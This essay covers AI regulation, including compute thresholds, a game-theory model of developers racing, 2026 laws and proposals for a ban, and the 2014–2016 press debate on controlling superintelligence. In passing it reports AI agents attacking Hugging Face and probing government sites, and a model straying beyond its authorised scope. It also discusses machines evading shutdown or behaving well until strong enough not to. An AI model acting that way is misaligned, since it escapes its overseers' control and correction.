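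In *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2018, Etzioni argued for regulation but called it a blunt and slow-moving instrument that politicians can easily distort. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes calls for "future proof" laws and warns against writing laws for one particular technology. A legislature that had regulated AI in 2016 would probably have written rules for driverless cars and missed language models.

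Governments usually regulate a product, such as a drug or an aeroplane, after something has gone wrong. The case for regulating AI sooner is that, in the view of Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017), it is developing too fast, and could have too large an effect, for people to learn only from mistakes. Which side is right depends on whether the mistakes can be undone. Scherer's example was the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs upset the American stock market within minutes. A stock exchange can at least in principle cancel a bad trade. If a mistake with a superintelligence could not be undone, the internet would be a poor precedent. But a rule written too early may also fail to prevent that mistake, because regulators don't know what the machine will be like.

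### What a rule needs

Any rule meant to keep advanced AI under control needs a measurable threshold, an inspector with access, a penalty large enough to change a company's decision, and coverage of every developer able to build the system.

The threshold was hard to set in 2016, because nobody could define AI. Scherer gave up and defined it as machines that do what would require intelligence if a person did it, a definition he cheerfully admitted was circular. He left a better one to his agency. Recent laws avoid the problem by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers estimate this number as 6 times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it learns from. A model with 200 billion values and 10 trillion tokens needs about

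6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

A developer can calculate the number of training operations before training starts, which makes it a convenient threshold. But it measures how much computation goes into a model rather than what the model can do. If better methods halved the training needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using an eighth as many, and the new model would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵. Regulators could lower the threshold regularly or test for dangerous abilities directly, though they can only test a model that already exists.

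Inspectors need access to more than the finished product, since the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal evaluation. They also need to be able to report problems without losing income. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI well and that industry self-regulation does not hold companies accountable. It proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. Private firms can probably hire experts more easily than a ministry can, but an inspector who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

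### Two developers in a race

The size of the penalty matters because developers compete. Suppose two of them each decide whether to race ahead or pause until their safety work catches up. If both pause, each gets a benefit of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Without a penalty, each developer does better by racing, whether the other pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Suppose a government detects racing with probability p and fines each developer it catches an amount F. A developer that races then pays an average fine of pF.

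| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 − pF | 1 − pF |

If its rival pauses, a developer does better by pausing than by racing when 3 > 4 − pF. If its rival races, the condition is 0 > 1 − pF. Both hold when the expected fine, pF, is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a fine of just over 2 is enough. If they catch one in a hundred, the fine must exceed 100, which is 25 times the highest payoff a developer can get by racing. Few companies could pay such a fine, so a government can't always make up for weak inspection with heavier penalties.

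Whether the law covers both developers matters just as much. If it covers only one, that developer pauses and gets 0 while its rival races and gets 4. The regulated developer is then worse off than it was without the law, and will complain to its legislators. Etzioni made this argument about countries in 2017, when he wrote that if the United States slowed down, nations like China would overtake it.

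The model leaves out several things, some of which make restraint easier. For example, real developers face the choice between pausing and racing repeatedly. Suppose each pauses for as long as the other does, and after each round there is a chance d of another. Continued pausing is then worth 3/(1 − d), while racing brings 4 at once and 1 in every later round, a total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Pausing is at least as good whenever d is 1/3 or more, even without a fine. Repetition encourages restraint only if each developer can see what the other is doing. It also fails to do so if the winner of one round gains a lead so large that there is no real second round, and a developer that expects to build the first superintelligence may believe it would gain such a lead.

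The model also leaves out the danger that makes a pause worth considering. Suppose a disaster would reduce each developer's payoff by 10, and its chance is 20 per cent if one developer races and 25 per cent if both do. Racing alone is now worth 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from pausing together. But if the rival is racing anyway, joining in is worth 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, while holding back is worth −2. Each developer would therefore pause if it were sure the other would too, and race if it were not. In that case an inspector trusted by both sides may achieve more than a fine. But a single developer who doesn't believe in the danger can prevent the pause, because it will race on the original payoffs and give the others a reason to follow.

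Finally, the table does not include the public. People who would die in a disaster, or who would wait longer for a new medicine during a pause, can act only through their governments.

### The rules of 2026

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include extra safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In New York, developers must register from November 2026, and the state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (WXXI News, "NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce", October). California has so far only recommended stronger powers, and the White House accord of September is voluntary.

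| Measure | Who is covered | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market | The Commission, which can demand access to a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers with models above 10²⁶ operations | A state office, mainly through developers' own reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
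| California's recommendations | All AI developers for the basic standards, with more for powerful models | Licensed independent auditors | The state could order a shutdown in an emergency |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | An outside auditor for each company | None |

Europe's maximum fine is far larger than New York's. Consider a company with $50 billion in annual revenue that expects to make $1 billion by breaking a rule. The European fine could reach $1.5 billion, so the company should comply if it thinks its chance of paying the full amount is above two thirds. The New York fine is too small to change the company's decision, even if detection were certain. In New York, publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine, since a company that has to report an incident to the state will also have to explain it to its customers.

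The European rules are weaker on models that a company doesn't release, because most duties apply only when it puts a model on the market. A developer could use an unreleased model for months to write its own software and train the next model. The developer could also lose control of the unreleased model, as the incidents during testing showed.

Scherer doubted that state laws could do much, because a state can regulate only a small fraction of AI research. This objection applies to both Illinois' SB 315 and the RAISE Act, but it is weaker than it was in 2016, at least for developers that want customers in those states, as the largest ones do. States cannot rely on federal support, however. According to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, President Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI and prefers a voluntary partnership in which intelligence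 agencies examine frontier models before release.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. In September 2026 he changed course and ordered a study of the same idea. The order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but did not itself require a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reported. SB 1047 went further in that it would have required safeguards before training began, according to Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, quoted in UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*.

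The recommendations came out on 18 November and are stronger than the order suggested. The state would set basic standards for every AI developer and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The testing would cover unreleased models, where the European rules leave a gap. The state could also limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. Large developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to act.

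Gillian Hadfield was one of the four experts behind the recommendations, which resemble her plan for private regulators but also try to deal with its main weakness, that auditors can lose their independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they evaluate. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts suggest that the state license auditors, revoke the licenses of those who lose their independence, and perhaps choose which auditor examines which company. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of the current 15 days. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give the state something to measure if it decided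 to limit self-improvement.

None of this is law yet. California's legislators return on 7 December, and voters have chosen Xavier Becerra to succeed Newsom. Even under a complete version, a developer in another country that did no business in California could still build the same system.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September, committing to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported that month in "'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...". In the race model, the accord may improve p a little but leaves F at zero. It may be most useful for letting companies reassure one another, if the auditors' findings reach anyone outside the audited company.

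### Voluntary restraint

Companies' own promises have a mixed record. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". Under the new policy, it would not pause alone unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The race model predicts this behavior from a developer that fears the danger but can't be sure what its rivals will do. The change also shows that a promise offers little protection when the company that made it can rewrite it.

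OpenAI's conduct later in the year is evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. In September it paused the training of its latest models, as the Associated Press reported in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...". It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". No law required either decision, and both must have been expensive.

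They are weaker evidence that restraint would last. OpenAI stopped after its agents had embarrassed it in public, while investigators and politicians were watching. A model that strays beyond its instructions is also hard to sell, so the safe choice made more commercial sense than usual. Restraint would be harder with a model that behaves well in every test, would earn a great deal, and worries only a few of the company's own researchers. If the company could end a pause on such a model whenever it liked, the pause would probably be short.

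Some company leaders have called for slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported that month in "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...".

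The evaluators matter more than the endorsements because they could show each company that the other was really holding back, an assurance the developers in the race model lacked. But no agreement says how much the companies should slow down, and rivals who agreed on a pace between themselves might break competition law unless a government approved. In the same week, Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax and urged American companies to keep ahead of China.

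### A ban on superintelligence

Some people want a ban on superintelligence rather than a slower pace, because they think nobody could control it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and controllably. Hinton signed it, as did the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for a ban, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another in the US Congress. No government has enacted a ban.

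The case for a ban is that the leading companies say they intend to build superintelligence and nobody knows how to do it safely, as MIRI's Aaron Scher told TVW. If a failure could kill everyone, fines and lawsuits afterwards would be useless, so legislators have to act before the system is built. Scher cited surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of that outcome at roughly 10 per cent, a risk at which a regulator would not license an aeroplane. A ban would still allow less powerful systems, including most of those that might find new medicines.

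Opponents of a ban on superintelligence reply that there is no agreed point at which a very capable system becomes superintelligent, and that a test that detected one would come too late. A workable ban would have to forbid something that comes earlier and is easier to measure, such as training runs above a certain size or AI systems that design their own successors. This would also forbid some harmless work. Supporters can accept that, since speed limits also slow some drivers who would have been safe going faster. But the limit on training runs would have to fall as training methods improved, and each reduction would affect more companies and universities.

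Scientists might never reach the consensus needed to lift the ban if they took "safely" to mean a proof that covers every situation. But the statement doesn't require proof, and a ban could give researchers time to collect other evidence.

Enforcement across borders is the most serious problem. Scherer thought a treaty on AI was very unlikely unless countries already had national regulation or strongly agreed that AI posed a global catastrophic risk. National regulation is now partly in place, but there is no strong agreement about the risk, as Trump's remark about a hoax shows. If one capable country stayed out, a ban elsewhere could leave the technology to that country, though any country that took the danger seriously would gain little by winning such a race.

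### Who gains from the fear

Some critics suspect that warnings about superintelligence serve the companies that issue them. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* recounts that Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported him within days. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Licences and paperwork can both keep new competitors out. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million spends half. The Conversation suggested in 2017 that large companies might benefit most from AI regulation.

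LeCun puts the objection more strongly, telling TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because people will get nearly all their information through AI. If he is right, a licensing system meant to keep AI under control could give a few companies power over everyone else.

Much depends on how legislators write the rule. New York's law applies its main duties only to developers with very large models and more than $500 million in revenue, so it burdens the biggest companies and spares their small competitors. California's basic standards for all developers are more open to the objection. Large companies also oppose some rules, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did with SB 1047. An interested party can still be telling the truth, and some warnings come from outside the AI companies. MIRI sells no AI, and Jacob Coxon had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic before he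 warned that the company's technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

A related complaint is that fear of a future superintelligence distracts people from harm that AI is doing now. Etzioni thought the valid concerns were about weapons, jobs and privacy. *Eyes on AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discussed his work and agreed that existential fears did not justify regulating all AI development, but disputed his suggestion that AI otherwise needed little regulation. The complaint has some force because legislatures have limited time and few experts, so work on self-improving machines leaves less time for problems such as biased hiring software.

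California's legislators have nevertheless addressed both kinds of harm. In September 2026, while the state was preparing to study kill switches, Newsom signed dozens of bills that dealt with AI's effects on children, workers and people who live near data centres. The same rules can also help with both kinds of harm. Auditors who check whether a model can break into computers help guard against criminals who might use it and against a model that acts on its own, and a duty to report incidents covers both.

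## How did the press and the experts argue the question from 2014 to 2016?

Until 2014, people argued about controlling superintelligence mainly in conference papers, academic collections and online forums. By the end of 2015, they were also arguing about it in newspapers, in the New Yorker and at a policy debate in Washington. The new audience heard many of the arguments about goals, boxes and off switches, but often in versions very different from the originals.

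### From a film to an open letter

On 1 May 2014 the Independent, a British newspaper, published an article by Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, though its editors put only Hawking's name in the headline. The four used the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, to warn that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They wrote that the long-term effect of AI would depend on whether anyone could control it at all.

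Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014 and became a New York Times bestseller. In August Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media that month as "buzzing" with such concerns. Bill Gates also recommended the book. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, quotes a talk in China in which Gates asked how people could fail to see "what a huge challenge this is".

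AI researchers had discussed the question among themselves before. In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of their main professional association, held a meeting about it at Asilomar in California. Bart Selman, one of the organisers, told Khatchadourian that the mood had been "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". In January 2015 Tegmark held a closed meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, lawyers and people who worked on AI safety. Someone advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but the participants listened to each other. The meeting led to an open letter, and Musk pledged $10 million for research.

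The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was much milder than the celebrities' warnings. Its signatories hoped AI might help end disease and poverty, and recommended research on how to gain such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They wrote that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", but did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the professional association's magazine printed it. The earliest signatories included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares, Yampolskiy, Hawking and Musk, as well as LeCun, Etzioni and Guruduth Banavar, who ran IBM's research on cognitive computing.

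None of these last three shared the alarm. LeCun did not want to talk about human-level intelligence because he didn't know what the term meant, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Wars* (2015). He and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, thought such AI was too distant to spend time on. According to Khatchadourian, Etzioni had called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex" but conceded that his field would one day have to face the philosophical questions. Banavar said in May 2015 that science fiction had created a false sense of conflict between people and machines. Signing the letter did not contradict these views, because the signatories had endorsed a research programme, not a forecast. The number of signatories was therefore no evidence that AI researchers expected a catastrophe.

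### How reviewers received Bostrom's book

The book was more cautious than its reputation suggests. Bostrom wrote in the preface that many of its points were probably wrong, and added in a note that he didn't know which ones. Khatchadourian found the book analytical and often lucid, but thought some parts were too speculative to take seriously, such as a passage about what it would mean for an AI to have an IQ of 6,455.

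*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) was one of the most careful reviews of Bostrom's book. Brundage thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people could go on ignoring the risks of AI. He also complained that numerous newspaper and magazine articles claimed to refute Musk and Gates by listing what current AI could not do. The limits of AI in 2015 did not refute Bostrom, who had allowed that highly intelligent machines might be decades away but argued that controlling them might take decades of research.

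Brundage also criticized Bostrom for recommending that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones while offering little guidance on which were which. He added that Bostrom wanted AI projects to collaborate but did not explain how to get competing companies to invest in one another.

Other researchers objected to the *intelligence explosion*, the idea that a machine able to improve itself would quickly become far more intelligent than people. Brundage summarised three of them. Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so it can't be improved in any one place, and one project would be unlikely to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace looked for evidence that technologies improve faster when people spend more on them, as Bostrom's model assumed, and found surprisingly little. Bengio suspected that problems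 become exponentially harder until no mind can get further, which might explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Computers might then become as clever as humans, with quicker access to knowledge, but no cleverer.

These are good objections to the idea that a single machine could suddenly take over, but they do less to show that people could control the machines that might still be built. Even if Bengio was right about the wall, developers could still end up with millions of copies of a human-level system that knew far more than any person, and they would have to make sure the system accepted correction.

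### Lanier's "The Myth of AI"

News reports about Musk and Hawking prompted Lanier to record a talk, which the publisher John Brockman posted on his website Edge on 14 November 2014. Brockman invited comments of up to 500 words and listed 18 contributors, including Pinker, Brooks and Russell.

Lanier's swarm of killer drones was a small part of his case in *The Myth Of AI*. He liked the algorithms and had worked on some of them, but he objected to the story people told about them, in which engineers are creating a superior form of life. He called this a religious idea and thought it did three kinds of harm. It led researchers to promise too much, and their disappointed funders then brought on an *AI winter*, when money dries up and careers end. It made people too trusting, so they accepted a film recommendation from Netflix as intelligent without noticing how few films Netflix had. It also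 hid the human work behind the machine. Translation software, for example, depended on new examples that companies collected every day from millions of translators without paying them.

Lanier's most interesting remark was that if a shop's software learns from customers who have already followed its suggestions, nobody can tell whether it is measuring their tastes or shaping them. He thought the software would need somewhere to observe people it had not influenced. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle, which earns points only for answers that nobody reads, works on the same principle. Russell later used software that learns to manipulate its users as a main example of a badly chosen objective. So Lanier and the people he accused of religious thinking were worried about some of the same software, though neither side emphasized this in 2014.

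MIRI replied within weeks and suggested that some contributors had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book. It answered Lanier's point about drones in a footnote and spent the rest of its reply on other contributors' misunderstandings. It did not answer his points about unpaid translators and trusting customers, presumably because they had no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Lanier did not say what would happen if the AI he called fake became real. A year later he told Khatchadourian that it was a mistake even to call the matter a debate, because one doesn't want to criticise other people's religions.

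### The panels of 2015

In May 2015 the Wall Street Journal asked Banavar, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn how realistic and how urgent the concerns were (Siegel, 2015, *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat?*). Tallinn had helped to found two institutes that study existential risk.

Only Tallinn addressed control directly. He pointed out that an off switch works on a chess computer because the computer's model of the world covers only chess, not the opponent's ability to pull the plug. A machine with a general understanding of the world could predict an attempt to switch it off, and might have been programmed, perhaps unintentionally, to prevent it. He called this a purely theoretical problem for now. Rossi was more concerned about systems that already made delicate decisions in narrow fields, such as trading and medical diagnosis, and wanted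 researchers to align these with human values. Banavar stressed how well people and machines complement each other, since machines can sift huge amounts of data and people have common sense. That is a good reason to build such machines, but it doesn't address what happens to the partnership once machines have common sense too.

Tallinn had made the case for precaution more fully in an essay for Edge, *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* (2015). He wanted AI researchers to take care similar to that of the Manhattan Project scientists, who calculated before the first nuclear test whether an explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and destroy the Earth. The comparison works as a lesson in responsibility, but the physicists had equations for what they were checking, and nobody in 2015 had a comparable theory of how an advanced AI would behave.

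Also in May, Nature published *Robotics* (2015), in which four researchers wrote about how to reduce the risks of intelligent machines. Russell asked his colleagues to take a stand against weapons that choose their own targets. Russ Altman worried that only some patients would benefit from AI in medicine. Manuela Veloso described robots that escort visitors around her university and ask people for help when they get stuck. Sabine Hauert urged researchers who were annoyed by exaggerated headlines to talk to the public more. All four wrote about machines that people had already built or could build soon. Even Russell, who was publicly worried about superintelligence, wrote about weapons, so readers learned little about whether anyone could control a more capable machine.

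The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, held a debate on the question on 30 June. The five panellists were Russell, Soares, Veloso, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson (Krakovna, 2015, *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*).

Russell explained the danger without referring to evil machines. If a system takes more information into account than you do, looks further ahead, and has goals that are not exactly yours, "then you have a problem", he said, as reported by CIO, a magazine for technology managers. Such a system could avoid being shut down. He also thought that human values would be hard to build in, partly because people disagree about them. Soares warned of a catastrophe if people handled AI's development poorly. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat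 to Humanity?* (2015), Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should begin at once, but feared that "doomsday scenarios" would frighten away funding. Arkin wanted people to think about AI in the context of the problems they would use it to solve, and argued that without basic research nobody would have grounds for worrying about safety.

Veloso was the most confident. She thought people would come to trust AI as they had other computing, by using it until it became familiar. This works for a machine whose faults show up in ordinary use, but not for one that takes Bostrom's treacherous turn, behaving well until it is strong enough not to. Neither ITIF nor CIO records the panellists discussing this point with each other, though it was probably their most important disagreement.

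### Bostrom in the New Yorker

Khatchadourian had far more space than any of the panels, and he used some of it to let people on both sides explain themselves. Russell complained to him that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described were not real. Khatchadourian also followed Bostrom to a conference at the Royal Society in London, where a man in the audience objected that people "can't control basic computer worms". The man said that an advanced AI would be adaptive and spread over many machines, and that people would have to work with it, or for it. Bostrom, frustrated, replied that some people thought the problem hopeless and others thought it would solve itself, and that both views implied nobody needed to make an effort now.

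At the same conference, Khatchadourian asked Hinton, whose work had led to much of modern AI, whether people could control such a system. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said that a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

The comparison deserved more discussion, because its exception, a baby controlling its mother, is more hopeful than the general rule. The baby gets its way because evolution has made its mother care about it, not because it can outwit her or lock her up. Bostrom called this approach motivation selection. Hinton took up the idea ten years later, when he proposed that developers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct. But evolution had a very long time to produce that instinct, and mothers whose babies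 died because it was faulty left fewer descendants to inherit the fault. Developers might have only one chance to get it right.

In 2015 Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He was more pessimistic about governments than about machines, because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

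### Arguing past each other

Critics often argued against the idea of a machine that turns evil or becomes conscious, while Bostrom, Russell and MIRI worried about a machine that competently pursues the wrong objective. The table compares the claims some people attacked with the claims the other side made in the same exchange.

| Exchange | The claim under attack | The claim the other side made |
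|---|---|---|
| Edge, 2014: the physicist Lee Smolin and MIRI | Superintelligence is coming because computer chips keep improving at a steady rate | Nobody can date human-level AI precisely, but making it safe may take decades of preparation |
| Edge, 2014: Kevin Kelly, founding editor of Wired, and MIRI | An AI will selfishly make itself unalterable, though it is unclear what it would gain | An AI is more likely to achieve its goals if nobody can change them |
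| Washington, 2015: ITIF's announcement of the debate and Russell | Computers like the villains of that summer's films will threaten mankind | A system with more foresight than people and slightly different goals may avoid being shut down |

Kelly at least asked a question that had an answer, and Omohundro had given it years earlier with his book-loving machine.

The confusion about consciousness was at least as common. A machine that drains a stream to water a farm only has to do arithmetic. Whether it is conscious would hardly affect what it does to the stream, though it would matter a great deal to how people ought to treat it. In January 2015 Edge published nearly 200 short essays on machines that think, and *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) collected passages from the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. Bart Kosko wrote that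 the algorithms are mostly additions and multiplications, and so are "not likely to suddenly wake up one day and take over the world". Kai Krause thought consciousness was far more complex than experts assumed, and called the idea of one large machine overtaking people laughable.

Sympathetic journalists made the same mistake. In *Artificial intelligence*, a long interview with Bostrom in the Financial Times, Thornhill (2016) describes the control problem as how to ensure that computers "do not acquire a mind of their own". But Bostrom argues that a machine could keep exactly the goal its designers gave it and still be a disaster.

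The critics were only partly to blame for misunderstanding the argument. MIRI acknowledged that some contributors to Edge might have been answering arguments they had heard from other people, and the best-known warnings offered few other arguments to answer. Musk said in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", which clearly suggested malice. Hawking's sentence to the BBC did not explain how the machines would end the human race. Someone who had only read the newspapers could reasonably have thought that the argument was about hostile robots.

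### Where they really disagreed

A careful reading of Bostrom's book would not have settled all of the disputes. Thomas Dietterich, the president of the AI researchers' association and an early signatory of the open letter, accepted that an intelligence explosion was possible. In his essay for Edge, he divided the process into four steps. A system would have to run experiments on the world, discover simpler ways to reason about it, design new computing methods, and give those methods the freedom and resources to repeat the process. He thought only the last step was dangerous, and proposed preventing an explosion by limiting the resources that a system can pass on to what it designs. He considered the objection that a devious system might talk people into giving it more resources to be science fiction. He argued that engineers limited the resources of new programs every day and that this was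 easy in practice.

Dietterich disagreed with Yudkowsky and Bostrom about containment, and the incidents of 2026 offer some evidence on the question. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents showed that limiting what a capable system can reach is harder than he suggested. It did not test his fourth step itself, because the agents persuaded nobody to let them out and were not designing successors.

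Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google and Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook, questioned how much intelligence can achieve. He had spent an hour reading and thinking about the conflicts in the Middle East without finding a solution, and was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would have failed too. He also pointed out that some mathematical problems can't be solved by any amount of intelligence. He was probably right on both points, but a machine would not need to solve problems that hard to avoid being switched off, because it would only have to outplan its operators.

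Kelly made a related argument in a later essay, that intelligence has many dimensions and so it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than humans. Russell answered in *Human Compatible* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by this reasoning it makes no sense to call humans smarter than chimpanzees either, which he thought would be little comfort to the chimpanzees. The book also has a section, "Instantly Regrettable Remarks," on what he considered the worst arguments of well-known AI researchers. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Russell wrote that he had yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that poorly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk. He was too hard on his opponents, since Bengio's argument about a wall and Dietterich's about limits are both reasonable, even if neither settles the matter.

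People also disagreed about the effects of the debate itself. Atkinson thought warnings would make AI research lose funding, while Lanier thought exaggerated promises would. Investors have instead put more money into AI than ever before. When Khatchadourian told Bostrom that researchers were becoming interested in privacy, jobs and driverless cars, Bostrom was dismayed, because he feared these issues would "swallow up" concern for the longer term. He then reflected that it might be useful to build bridges.

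### How the coverage worked

Most of the imagery in the debate came from films. ITIF mentioned *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, *Ex Machina* and *Terminator: Genisys* in its announcement, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?*, then asked whether the sky was really falling. It ended its summary of the debate with a joke about Sarah Connor, the heroine of the Terminator films, and CIO's reporter compared Russell's warning to *Metropolis* and *2001*. In their essay for Edge, the founders of DeepMind, including Hassabis, blamed Hollywood for the doomsday images in the media. Film references attract readers, but the computer in a film usually has the motives of a human villain, so a journalist who opens with the Terminator suggests malice before quoting an expert who denies it.

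The press also relied heavily on quotations from celebrities. A video from the World Science Festival goes from HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*, to Musk and then to Hawking. In between, the narrator says that more than 150 experts signed a 2015 open letter urging caution about AI in weapons. The narrator seems to confuse the January letter, which does not mention weapons, with a separate letter on autonomous weapons from that July.

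Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traced how such prominent people shaped the idea of AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. He considers their expertise in other fields undeniable and their knowledge of AI questionable. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, he adds that Hawking and Musk influenced policy discussions despite having little or no experience of programming AI. This fairly describes who got the headlines, as the Independent's treatment of Russell illustrates. It doesn't refute the warnings, because Russell was one of the world's leading experts on AI and agreed with Hawking. The newspapers turned the article into a weak argument from authority, although it contained better arguments.

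Sceptics responded by citing experts of their own. In January 2015 Popular Science published an article called "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". Bengio's argument about elephants comes from that article, but he also says in it that "we just don't know enough" to do more than guess, so the headline overstated what he claimed to know. Khatchadourian found the same pattern in a pair of headlines, one asking "Will super-intelligent machines kill us all?" and the other reporting that artificial intelligence "will not end human race". In 2016 Etzioni and his critics continued the argument by interpreting a survey in conflicting ways.

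The press also misreported numbers. In May 2015 the Epoch Times, an American newspaper, compiled the opinions of AI academics. DaveS7, a reader of the technology site Slashdot, quoted the newspaper's claim in *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI* that 18 per cent of 170 leading experts believed that a superintelligence would unleash an existential catastrophe. In the survey, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, each expert had divided 100 per cent among five possible outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The 18 per cent was the average probability they gave to the worst outcome. The average would be the same if all 170 put the risk at 18 per cent or if about 31 were certain of disaster and the other 139 saw no risk at all. The newspaper's version fits only the second case, which is much less likely.

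Short formats left out the conditions on which the argument depends. Bostrom's claim was roughly that if people build a superintelligence before they have solved the control problem, the result will probably be catastrophic. Suppose two experts both think there is an even chance that someone will build one this century, and a 20 per cent chance that it would then escape control, so they agree that the overall risk is 10 per cent. If a newspaper asks them whether AI is an existential threat, one may say yes because 10 per cent is terribly high, and the other may say no because disaster is unlikely. The newspaper can then present them as opponents. More recently, The Conversation polled experts in this way. One contributor answered yes while noting that today's systems lack human-level intelligence, and another wrote that any existential risks were "in our decisions", though someone could easily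 believe both.

Even the most pessimistic scientists at the ITIF debate didn't want to stop AI research. CIO's reporter called this a paradox, but it is one only if a person has to be either for AI or against it. Russell wanted research to continue, with people changing its direction if it was leading somewhere they didn't like. Similarly, the "kill switch" headlines of 2016 made a paper about training sound like a description of an emergency device.

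Academic studies of this coverage are useful but limited. Horvathova, in a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, examined how British news articles mix the language of science fiction with reports about AI as an existential risk. Her close reading of selected articles can show how journalists build such a story but not how often they do. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, blames the AI field itself, arguing that its researchers have made bold predictions since the early days because its basic concepts are vague and excitement is profitable. That habit predates *Transcendence* and the Terminator, though they probably made such predictions easier to promote.

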